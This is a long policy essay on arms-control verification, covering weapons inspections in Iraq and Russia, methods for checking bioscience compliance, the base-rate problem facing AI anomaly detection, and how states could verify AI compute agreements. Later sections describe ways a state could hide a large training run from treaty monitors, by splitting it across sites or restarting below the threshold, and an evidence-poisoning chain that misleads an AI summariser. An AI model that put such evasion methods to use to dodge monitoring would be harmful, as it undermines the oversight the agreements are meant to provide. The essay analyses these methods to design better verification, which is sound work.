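By contrast, MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (January 2003) argued that inspections had kept Iraq's capacity for such weapons acceptably low. The inspectors had found no biological stockpile when they left again that March, before the United States and its allies invaded.

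The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpile either. American forces later recovered several thousand chemical munitions, but these dated from the 1980s. Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) concludes that the inspectors' persistence left Iraq largely disarmed, but that nobody outside the country believed it.

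### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even though it apparently had little left to hide. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam feared that the United States would exploit what the inspectors saw. At the time, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams, and it reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

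The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to show them. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. High-level American officials were largely unaware that Iraq's leaders feared for the regime's safety, and took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

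This evidence is convincing for the later 1990s, but it explains the earlier years less well, because Iraq did have something to hide then. According to UNSCOM, Iraq acknowledged that it had decided in 1991 to limit its disclosures so that it could keep substantial weapons and capabilities.

Fear of spies also does not fully explain Iraq's poor declarations. Iraq could have written an honest history of its biological programme without letting anyone into a palace. Some documents might have exposed the Special Security Office, but in March 1998 a team of 18 experts from 15 countries found serious gaps in every part of the account, including purchases and research.

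Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers another explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*, arguing that sanctions left Iraqi leaders in a trap. Further revelations would make it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial would also keep them in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling the officials who were supposed to carry out their policy. The Foreign Service Journal adds that Saddam thought the United States must already know the true state of his weapons, so he would have seen little point in proving it. Some investigators concluded after the war that he had wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons, although Coe and Vaynman reject this.

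Iraq could have had several of these motives at once. Coe and Vaynman go further than their evidence when they claim that without the transparency–security trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. Their claim assumes that the United States would have rewarded openness. MERIP pointed out that replacing the Iraqi government was American policy, though not the official policy of any other member of the Security Council. A ruler has little to gain by complying if he expects his enemy to try to remove him anyway.

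### The visits to Russia and back

The other search began in the last year of the Soviet Union. Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector, had given Britain and the United States detailed information about Biopreparat, the civilian cover for part of the Soviet weapons programme. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev invited both countries to visit Biopreparat's sites. David Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in every visit and also inspected Iraq, described the process in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. The governments first had to agree on the sites, the length of the visits and even the visitors' vaccinations. These long negotiations gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

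The team visited four institutes in January 1991. At one, the hosts kept it out of some laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules applied. At another, the team learned more from technical staff, who let slip that they were doing research on smallpox, than from the official tour. Senior officials then contradicted the staff.

That December a Soviet team visited four American sites of its own choosing, three of which had contributed to the weapons programme that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict equipment, and claimed that the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve. One member was Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy director, who had assumed that the Americans were lying about their programme. He later wrote that the trip had convinced him the programme was over, but his government made the accusation anyway.

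In September 1992 the three governments formalized the visits in what became known as the Trilateral Process. Boris Yeltsin's government agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. The process began with a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute, with American and British observers. According to Kelly, the observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on, but the observers thought the inquiry was superficial.

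American and British teams then visited four Russian sites between October 1993 and January 1994. Each round was limited to four sites, and the Russians defined a site by legal boundaries rather than geography. If a suspicious building next door belonged to another organisation, the visitors could see it only by giving up a different site. Even so, at three of the four sites they found evidence of activity after the convention had come into force, including space for equipment to fill weapons.

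In February and March 1994 the Russians visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, an American government laboratory for animal diseases, and Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool. One Pfizer site still contained a plant that the United States had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons. The plant had been out of use for decades, but nobody had wanted to pay to demolish it. The Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax. The company had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and Kelly says it showed, with help from government advisers, that it had done nothing illegal.

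Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but he believed the drug industry's reaction helped lead the United States to reject the inspection protocol in 2001.

### Why the process stopped at military sites

Biopreparat was only part of the Soviet programme, and the armed forces had their own laboratories. The 1992 agreement promised access to non-military sites, so the three governments still had to agree on rules for visiting military ones. They discussed these rules in London and Moscow in 1994 but did not reach agreement. The United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their former weapons programmes. Russia offered nothing in return at first, and its presentation that October fell well short of what the two governments had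 expected.

The talks also stalled over access to sites in other countries, including former Soviet republics. They ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state never answered. Western leaders were pursuing other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed, and Kelly thought the biggest challenge was keeping their attention on the visits.

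Even a purely defensive laboratory has secrets, so Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories is weak evidence of weapons work. Its reluctance to describe its past programme is harder to excuse, because the United States and Britain had already given accounts of their own in confidence, and describing old work would have exposed less than letting foreigners visit the laboratories.

Kelly regretted that the visits had become reciprocal. The Western governments wanted to investigate a suspected violation, but the return visits drew attention away from Russia and let it make counter-accusations. He thought tougher negotiation might have prevented this. But he acknowledged that reciprocity kept the process going and probably helped Soviet officials persuade the directors of secret institutes to admit foreigners. The UN could inspect Iraq without offering anything similar because Iraq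 had lost a war. Without that kind of pressure, Moscow probably would not have accepted one-sided inspections for long.

### Proving that something does not exist

Inspectors can prove that a country has a weapon by finding it, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. How strongly it suggests that the country has no weapon depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed.

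Suppose officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that a country is hiding weapons, and inspectors find none. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of finding any weapons that existed, the officials should lower their estimate to about 29 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.28). But if they believe the country hides weapons so well that the search had only a 10 per cent chance, their estimate should fall only to about 78 per cent (0.72 ÷ 0.92). American analysts reasoned much like this about Iraq. More searches would help only if they covered places, or used methods, that the earlier ones had not.

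Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors could have settled the question in Iraq by watching every possible site, at a small cost compared with war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group managed a search on this scale during an insurgency. But by then Saddam's government had fallen, and he no longer controlled the archives, scientists or palaces. The group's success is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could have done the same while he was in power.

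Both UNSCOM and Kelly had more confidence in a complete account of a country's past work. It gives inspectors specific claims to test against purchases, interviews and physical remains, and each confirmed claim makes the rest more believable. This works best if the country keeps its records and lets outsiders watch it destroy its weapons. Managed access also depends on cooperation. Kelly found that when hosts had not explained their past work credibly, visitors grew more suspicious of whatever the hosts kept covered.

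In 2002, Kelly saw a close parallel between Iraq and Russia. Both had denied and hidden their programmes for years, then admitted only part of the truth. He thought it "remotely possible" that both had ended their programmes. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had no biological stockpile. In Russia, the trilateral visits never reached the military laboratories, so inspectors could not establish whether the programme had ended.

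## What could be checked in biological research today, and could AI do it?

The inspectors of the 1990s relied mostly on documents, interviews and swabs, but outsiders can now observe and measure much more. In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) list dozens of methods, which they compiled for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) after a workshop with more than 30 specialists. They want something more informative than today's unchecked declarations and easier to agree on than inspectors with full powers. They don't claim that these methods could fully verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), because so much of the economy uses biology and peaceful work looks so much like hostile work.

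They suggest assessing a suspected weapons programme by its capacity, capability and intent. Capacity means the buildings, equipment, money and staff, capability means the knowledge to use them, and intent means what the government plans to do. Capacity is the easiest to observe, but it proves little. For example, Fort Detrick, once the centre of the American weapons programme, has expanded greatly since then and now does peaceful research. Intent usually decides whether the work breaks the convention, but no instrument can measure it, so outsiders have to infer it from mismatches between what scientists say they are doing and what they seem to be doing.

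### Declarations and visits

Declarations provide one side of that comparison. They show what a government is willing to state officially, and a false statement can embarrass it later. But submitting one every year is poor evidence of compliance. Russia is one of only nine countries that have done so since the scheme began in 1987, and it had a weapons programme in the Soviet era. The convention's small support office collects the forms but has little capacity to analyse them. Stiefel and colleagues would like it to publish a yearly assessment.

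Peer visits also let outsiders see inside a laboratory. France organised the first in 2013, and 43 countries had taken part in six such exercises by 2025. Visitors can confirm that a declared laboratory exists, and that its equipment and staff fit the work it is supposed to do. However, the host chooses the sites, so visitors learn nothing about the buildings it leaves out. The host also chooses the questions and controls who sees the results. Some critics have called the exercises largely illusory.

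Stiefel and colleagues suggest trying sampling on these visits. Visitors could swab the cracks and ventilation grates where residues survive cleaning, or test the wastewater. They could also test the staff's blood for antibodies, which would reveal past exposure to a disease. They would need medical records to interpret the results, since a vaccinated worker may have antibodies too.

The choice of laboratory test also affects how much the host reveals. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen piece of DNA many times, so that even a trace becomes detectable. Visitors can use it to learn whether anthrax is present, for example, and very little else. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect an organism that nobody thought to look for, but it could also expose a company's most valuable engineered strain.

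PCR is therefore more like the neutron detector that New START's inspectors used, which checked for one thing agreed in advance. A host can accept PCR more easily, but a cheat can defeat it by working with an organism that is not on the list. Neither test shows why an organism is there, and a laboratory that makes anthrax vaccine will have anthrax in it.

### What outsiders can learn without going in

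NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* reports that in 2024 satellite images revealed a major expansion of Sergiev Posad-6, a Russian laboratory with historic links to biological weapons. In Soviet times it was a military site called Zagorsk-6, so it was among the places that American and British visitors never reached in the 1990s.

The design of such a building can suggest how dangerous the planned work is, because laboratories that handle deadly organisms need special ventilation and controlled entrances. Infrared sensors can show which parts of the building give off heat, and therefore when people are using them. But Russia would need much the same building whether it planned to develop vaccines, study how to defend its soldiers or make weapons.

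Other governments can still compare the overhead images with Russia's yearly declaration and ask Russia to explain any difference. Without a convincing answer, the images may only make Russia's rivals more suspicious.

Scientific papers and patents show who is working on what, and with whom. Software can sort through far more of them than people can, and may detect that an institute's research no longer fits its stated purpose. This method depends on scientists publishing their work, which they do to build their careers, so it works badly for a secret programme, whose scientists will publish nothing or only the harmless part of their work.

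Trade records helped UN inspectors to identify Iraq's missing growth media and expose its programme. Customs officials around the world now record these materials under a common code, and the UN publishes national totals, but the totals don't identify the buyer or the purpose. Iraq's missing 20 tonnes stood out because its hospitals needed so little. In a country that legitimately used 2,000 tonnes a year, the same amount would be 1 per cent of the total and might be mistaken for a clerical error.

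Records of DNA orders would reveal more about the research itself. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialised companies, and some of these companies check whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. A series of orders, or of requests to commercial AI services that design proteins, could show whether a laboratory's work matches its declared project. But the companies own these records and rarely share them, and their customers' orders contain trade secrets.

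A government can also avoid leaving such records by making its own DNA. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, according to a Science headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, but the rules' stated purpose was to deter terrorists, who are more likely than governments to need an outside supplier.

### Investigating an outbreak

Sometimes the first public evidence of a programme is an unexplained outbreak, as it was at Sverdlovsk. Investigators can now sequence the organism, compare it with known strains and look for signs of alteration. Algorithms trained on engineered DNA can suggest which laboratory made the changes. These methods are less helpful if the organism is a natural strain that escaped from a laboratory. Even if investigators trace it to its source, they still have to find out whether the staff were working on a vaccine or a weapon.

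Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that only the investigation of an outbreak can demonstrate a violation. They wrote for the International Science Council, which represents scientific academies and unions. They think it is a mistake to expect a yes-or-no answer about a country's whole biological industry, since a network of small laboratories with desktop DNA machines could produce a weapon. They would instead rate each country on a scale, according to how well it reports its work, guards its laboratories and screens DNA orders.

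That last claim is too strong. The convention bans developing and stockpiling weapons, which may never make anybody ill, and Iraq had to admit its programme because it could not explain its purchases. The rating scale would help to decide which countries need assistance, but it would be a poor guide to which ones to trust. A well-organised state with excellent safety rules and punctual reports could run a secret weapons programme and would still score better than a poor country with no programme and no money for paperwork.

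### Trump's promise of an AI verification system

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on reckless experiments abroad. He said his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN would play a constructive part in it.

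This was surprising, because the United States had rejected the inspection protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss verification since. But Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), by the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that the White House and the State Department published no document explaining the plan.

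American officials gave more detail on 15 December, at a lunchtime event in Geneva beside the convention's annual meeting. The first question on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. He suggested that AI could

- help countries fill in their declarations, and improve the declarations themselves
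- flag research that might cause concern
- watch supply chains, and detect and trace biological incidents
- improve the screening of DNA orders

These are reasonable uses, but most of them would help a government manage biology in its own country rather than detect cheating by a rival. DiNanno mentioned verification in his closing remarks but did not connect it to AI. An audience member asked how anyone would test such a system and keep people's confidence in it, and The Trench reports that the speakers avoided the question.

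The United States did not submit a paper on the idea to the December talks. According to CBW Events (2026), the only paper on the official page shortly before the working group's August 2026 session was from Iran, about attacks on medical and biological facilities. American diplomats had meanwhile tried to narrow the proposed talks on verification.

Some specialists thought the lack of detail mattered less than the change of attitude. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised other countries to stop analysing the proposal and use the political opening. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review argued that AI could process the data needed for verification much faster than human analysts. After hearing the officials in Geneva, Zanders concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind.

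Russia's defence ministry has proposed a binding protocol that would include lists of organisms, toxins and equipment, according to News.ru's *Стали известны меры России по укреплению конвенции о запрете биооружия*. Zakaria and Naik think such lists give false comfort, because scientists can now turn a seemingly harmless organism into a dangerous one.

In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked for a review of the procedures under which the UN Secretary-General investigates alleged chemical and biological attacks. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) quotes their statement. The procedures date from 1990, which is a good reason to update them, but a review would give governments a chance to make investigations harder to start.

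Better software would not settle these disputes. Frederico Meyer, who chairs the working group, said in December 2025 that the "biggest gap" in controlling biological weapons was the international situation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*.

### Four true alarms and a hundred false ones

An AI system would also face a statistical problem, even if every government supported it. Under the usual plan, software would learn what normal research looks like and flag laboratories that differ. Stiefel and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual laboratory is not necessarily breaking the rules. When violations are rare, the great majority of flagged laboratories will be innocent.

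Suppose the world has 10,000 laboratories and five of them are breaking the convention. Suppose also that the system catches 80 per cent of violating laboratories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Innocent laboratories | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |

The system raises about 104 alarms, of which only four are true, so a flagged laboratory has about a 4 per cent chance of being a violator. For half the alarms to be true, the system could wrongly flag no more than about 0.04 per cent of innocent laboratories, a twenty-fifth of the share it wrongly flags here.

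This would still help investigators decide where to look, since they would have about 100 places to examine instead of 10,000 and would probably find most of the violators there. But a government that made an accusation after every alarm would be wrong 25 times out of 26. Frequent false alarms would also make a deal harder to sustain, as Coe and Vaynman pointed out.

A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, about three violators and one innocent laboratory would remain. But the checks would probably not be independent. A large vaccine factory might fail the first because it buys a lot of growth media and the second because it has large fermenters. If half of the 100 innocent laboratories failed again, the investigators would have three violators among more than 50 suspects. Visits might tell them apart, but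 somebody would have to carry them out, and the BWC's support office is less than a hundredth the size of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The figures of 80 per cent and 1 per cent are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find. Programmers usually measure a system's accuracy by testing it on many cases where they know the answer. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays published by the NTI, cites a study of the 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Only 23 had, or probably had, a programme at some point. Another three considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

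So human suspicion has been wrong about nearly half of these countries. The study also shows that a computer would have little to learn from. Twenty-three programmes over a century are a small sample, and many of them used methods that a modern programme might not need. The sample also excludes programmes that nobody discovered.

### Planted evidence

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the system. A hostile government could plant evidence to make a rival's laboratories look guilty. If it got another 200 innocent laboratories flagged, only about one alarm in 76 would be true. A state that was cheating could do the same to its own innocent laboratories to make the real alarm harder to find.

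In *Evidence Poisoning*, the Dutch investigator Nico Dekens explains how false material comes to look reliable. Someone posts a forged document. Other accounts share it, a website rewrites it as news, and an AI tool summarises "several sources" that all go back to the same forgery. An analyst who counts the sources will think they confirm one another. Dekens writes about online investigations in general, but an AI system that read the open web for signs of weapons work would have the same weakness.

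Biology already attracts this kind of deception. Training slides by the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, 2026) describe campaigns that present public health laboratories as military sites and quote false experts in support. Such deception is common enough that a group of governments launched a tracker in 2025 to record disinformation about biological and other such weapons (Lentzos and Bowsher, *CBRN disinformation as strategic weapon*).

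Some evidence is harder to fake. A foreign supplier keeps its own copy of a sales record, so a forger would have to change both copies. Inspectors can seal a sample in front of witnesses and send parts of it to several laboratories. Zakaria and Naik also suggest keeping laboratory records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes easy to detect, though a scientist could still enter a false record. The methods most resistant to forgery tend to need access to a laboratory or a company's files, which governments have been unwilling to give.

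### Can openness spread dangerous knowledge?

Niels Bohr wanted full access to scientific discoveries. In biology that could be dangerous, because a skilled person may need little more than a description to make a virus more infectious. Copying a uranium plant takes years even with the plans, whereas a laboratory can receive a genetic sequence in seconds and order the DNA.

Checking compliance could spread this knowledge in several ways. Inspectors who sequenced every organism in a biodefence laboratory would take home a description of the most dangerous ones. A shared database of who held which strains would help thieves, as well as governments planning their own programmes. Stiefel and colleagues also want members to agree on what a modern weapons programme would look like, so that everyone knows what to search for. Some of the experts they consulted worried that such a description would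 serve as instructions, or help a cheat work out what to avoid.

The same problem applies to Trump's idea of a system that everyone can trust. If members know exactly what the software looks for, a country that is cheating can make its work look normal. If they don't know, a country that is flagged can't judge whether the alarm is fair. Russia and the United States would probably not accept findings from each other's secret software.

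Governments can reduce the danger by telling one another where a project takes place, who pays for it, which organisms it involves and what safety rules apply, without publishing the experimental steps. Inspectors can use PCR to answer a narrow question and leave the full genetic sequence with the host country. Withholding methods helps keep them from spreading, but it also makes cheating easier to hide, because the methods would often show that the work was meant for a weapon.

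### Why transparency is not enough

Bertherat and colleagues at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to restrain a biological arms race. Transparency can make states more confident that others are complying with the convention.

The reasons a state might want biological weapons help to show what transparency can't do. In the same collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane describe several. A government may wrongly suspect its rivals of having such weapons. It may want to damage an enemy's economy deniably, or to have a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons. Officials may also keep a programme going because their careers depend on it, whatever their leaders want.

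Openness directly addresses only the mistaken suspicion. It can make the other plans riskier by raising the chance of discovery, but a government that wants a deniable weapon will not stop wanting one because its neighbours have opened their laboratories. Yassif, Korol and Kane therefore also want better ways to trace an attack to its source and a credible penalty for those responsible.

The United States bet that transparency was unnecessary when it accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors, and the Soviet weapons programme showed the risk. UNIDIR's researchers are therefore probably right that transparency is necessary where a state sees real military value in biological weapons. For the many countries that have no interest in them, more openness mainly helps to prevent false accusations.

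### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

In August 2026, after reports that American scientists had used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria, there were new calls for a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. James Lewis called the idea "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American research institute.

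He thinks an agreement would need a shared sense of danger, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a shared wish to act on it. He sees neither. Russia's thinking on AI is unclear, while China worries about the risks but seems to believe it can manage them without slowing down. China might also join talks to hold back American progress. Each additional country in the talks would make agreement harder.

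The technical side is no easier, because controls on biological equipment affect so many legitimate users. Negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, for example. Lewis also says that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use. He doesn't think AI changes this, though it may help somebody design a more sophisticated weapon.

Much of this is a persuasive argument against a new treaty. But Lewis also says that governments should ask what they need to add to existing agreements, including the BWC, and the best reply starts with that question. The convention already bans a weapon designed with AI, because it defines biological weapons by their purpose and not by how they are made, so governments don't need to negotiate a new prohibition. The convention lacks a way to check compliance, but some checking needs no agreement with a rival. Any government can buy satellite images,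 study trade figures and regulate its own DNA companies. Willing countries can visit one another's laboratories without waiting for Russia or China.

If Lewis is right that biological weapons are hard to use, an agreement is also easier to keep, because a state that cheated would gain little. But the Soviet Union cheated anyway, so states should not rely on this. AI might also make the weapons more predictable, which would make states more tempted to build them.

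The reply is weakest when satellites or trade figures reveal something suspicious. Inspectors may then know which laboratory to visit, but the government still has to let them in. In 2025 China called for a binding protocol with verification, which suggests that it may be less opposed to checks in biology than Lewis's account of its attitude to AI implies. However, a country can easily support inspections while others are blocking them.

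## What would an AI agreement ask states to check?

Whether the Biological Weapons Convention forbids a piece of work depends on the work's purpose, which inspectors cannot see. A promise to "develop AI safely" would be even harder to check. Suppose states A and B both make this promise, and A then trains a large model without outside observers and says it took every precaution. B thinks the precautions were poor. Neither can prove the other wrong, because they never agreed on what "safely" meant.

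### From a goal to a claim someone can test

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets a minimum standard that states can verify an agreement only if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence that another state could, at least in theory, discover. Promises about beliefs or intentions fail this standard, though they may still help to establish norms. A promise about where certain machines are would meet it.

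Researchers have worked on this problem for some years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) asked, among other things, how a developer could verify that its competitors were not cutting corners. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with American and Chinese authors, examine how the two countries could turn their goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, gives three examples of such claims:

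- These chips are only running finished models, not training new ones.
- The model on these chips is a particular one that has passed certain tests.
- This training run is using the code and data that the parties agreed on.

Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the examples are useful. However, all three claims could be true of a dangerous system, since a model can pass every agreed test and still do harm. Negotiators therefore have to consider both how easily an inspector could test a claim and how much of the danger it covers.

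MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that states would benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI.) Each of these is harder to check than the one before. Inspectors can count chips, and the use of chips may leave records, but nobody can determine a model's abilities by examining its weights.

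### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families. For each, they estimate whether states could verify an agreement today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
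| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | Work together on an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect a dangerous computation and respond | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States have long shared technology, but the receiver may distrust the sender. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal, the Pakistani government worried that the Americans could use it to stop Pakistan from firing its own weapons.

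Pooling is easier to check, because a joint institution normally shows its members what it does with their money. But one version, a single international project to build the riskiest AI, also requires a ban on building it anywhere else, which states would still have to verify.

An emergency switch that let foreign governments shut down a rogue AI system would also let an enemy shut down a useful one during a war. If several powers could veto its use, the switch might never be available when needed.

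The report finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they tried hard. It also finds that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, face obstacles that may rule out agreement. It adds that governments can already improve their chances of verifying an agreement by funding research and by keeping AI chips away from secret military equipment, so that later inspections expose fewer secrets.

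Harack and colleagues reached these conclusions under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could split training between many data centres at little cost, that methods would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. However, their "yes" for data centres is a forecast that depends on governments installing new equipment on a large scale and building a data centre that rivals would jointly check and secure. Harack and colleagues say that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable unless governments want to take these steps.

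### The limits in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose much stricter rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would prevent anyone from building it until the risks are under control.

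The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so if a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without permission, the coalition presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated intent. Inspectors then only have to establish what the developer did.

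The main limits are:

- The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- The draft forbids further training of a finished model above 10²³ operations. This covers models that already existed when the treaty took effect.
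- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with one small, unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a modest run undetected, but a forbidden run would take much longer.

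The ban would start at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high could be disastrous. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a substitute that inspectors can measure.

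The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the ban's threshold. These exemptions would bring back the problem of judging purpose, because officials would have to decide whether a model described as medical was really only for medical use.

### A reference agreement

A milder agreement makes a better test case, because governments could accept it without sharing MIRI's fears. In this reference agreement, A and B each promise to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations before it starts and to let the other monitor it. The threshold applies to the total operations that go into one model, wherever and whenever they take place. The agreement does not ban any run or require anyone to judge whether a model is safe.

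To verify it, B would have to test three claims about A:

- A has declared all its large clusters of chips.
- A's declared run used about as much compute as A said it would.
- The other work at A's declared sites does not add up to a second large run.

B can check the size of the declared run against records of what happened. Ruling out hidden clusters or disguised runs is harder, just as it was hard to confirm that Iraq had no hidden weapons. B would rely mainly on its intelligence services to find hidden clusters, and would need equipment or people inside the declared sites to detect disguised runs.

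A run of 10²⁶ operations takes a lot of hardware. Suppose A has 10,000 chips and each sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what Scher and colleagues assume for an H100. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. With 1,000 chips it would take more than three years.

### Why the threshold gets out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, which suggests that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

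After two years at that rate, A would need only a ninth as much compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 13 days. The run would also be well below the threshold, so A would not have to declare it.

The estimate describes an average past trend, and future gains may be slower or faster. After two years, the run would take 29 days if efficiency doubled each year, but less than five days if it increased fivefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Negotiators might have little warning of the next such invention.

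A training run of 10²⁶ operations will probably produce a more capable model every year, so a limit fixed at that number would become looser over time. Nuclear limits did not have this problem. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then.

A and B could keep lowering the threshold, but the agreement would then cover more and more of the economy. After two years, about 1,100 chips could match the original run in 116 days. After four years, about 120 could. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two after two years. Scher and colleagues admit that ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those.

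The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, let developers train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Governments would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

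This rule closes a gap in the compute limit but is much harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads. Officials would also have to judge whether a piece of research brought superintelligence closer, a kind of judgement the numerical limits were meant to avoid.

How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on what A and B fear. If each mainly fears that the other will pull ahead, the threshold may work for a long time, because the leading developers will probably use better methods to build stronger models, not just cheaper ones. If they fear a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, the threshold may protect them for only a few years.

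Changing the limits could also be difficult. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### What a compute limit misses

A could try to hide a large run by splitting it across several sites. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. If A divided its 10,000 chips equally among ten sites, each site would perform only 10²⁵ operations, but together they could still finish the run in about 116 days. The reference agreement counts all ten parts as one run. To enforce that rule, B's monitors would need to know whether work at different sites belonged to the same model.

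A could also stop just below the threshold and later present the rest of the training as a new run. A new run normally starts from random weights, so Harack and colleagues suggest requiring developers to take their random numbers from a source that others can verify. Inspectors would compare those numbers with the first saved copy of the model to confirm that the run started from scratch.

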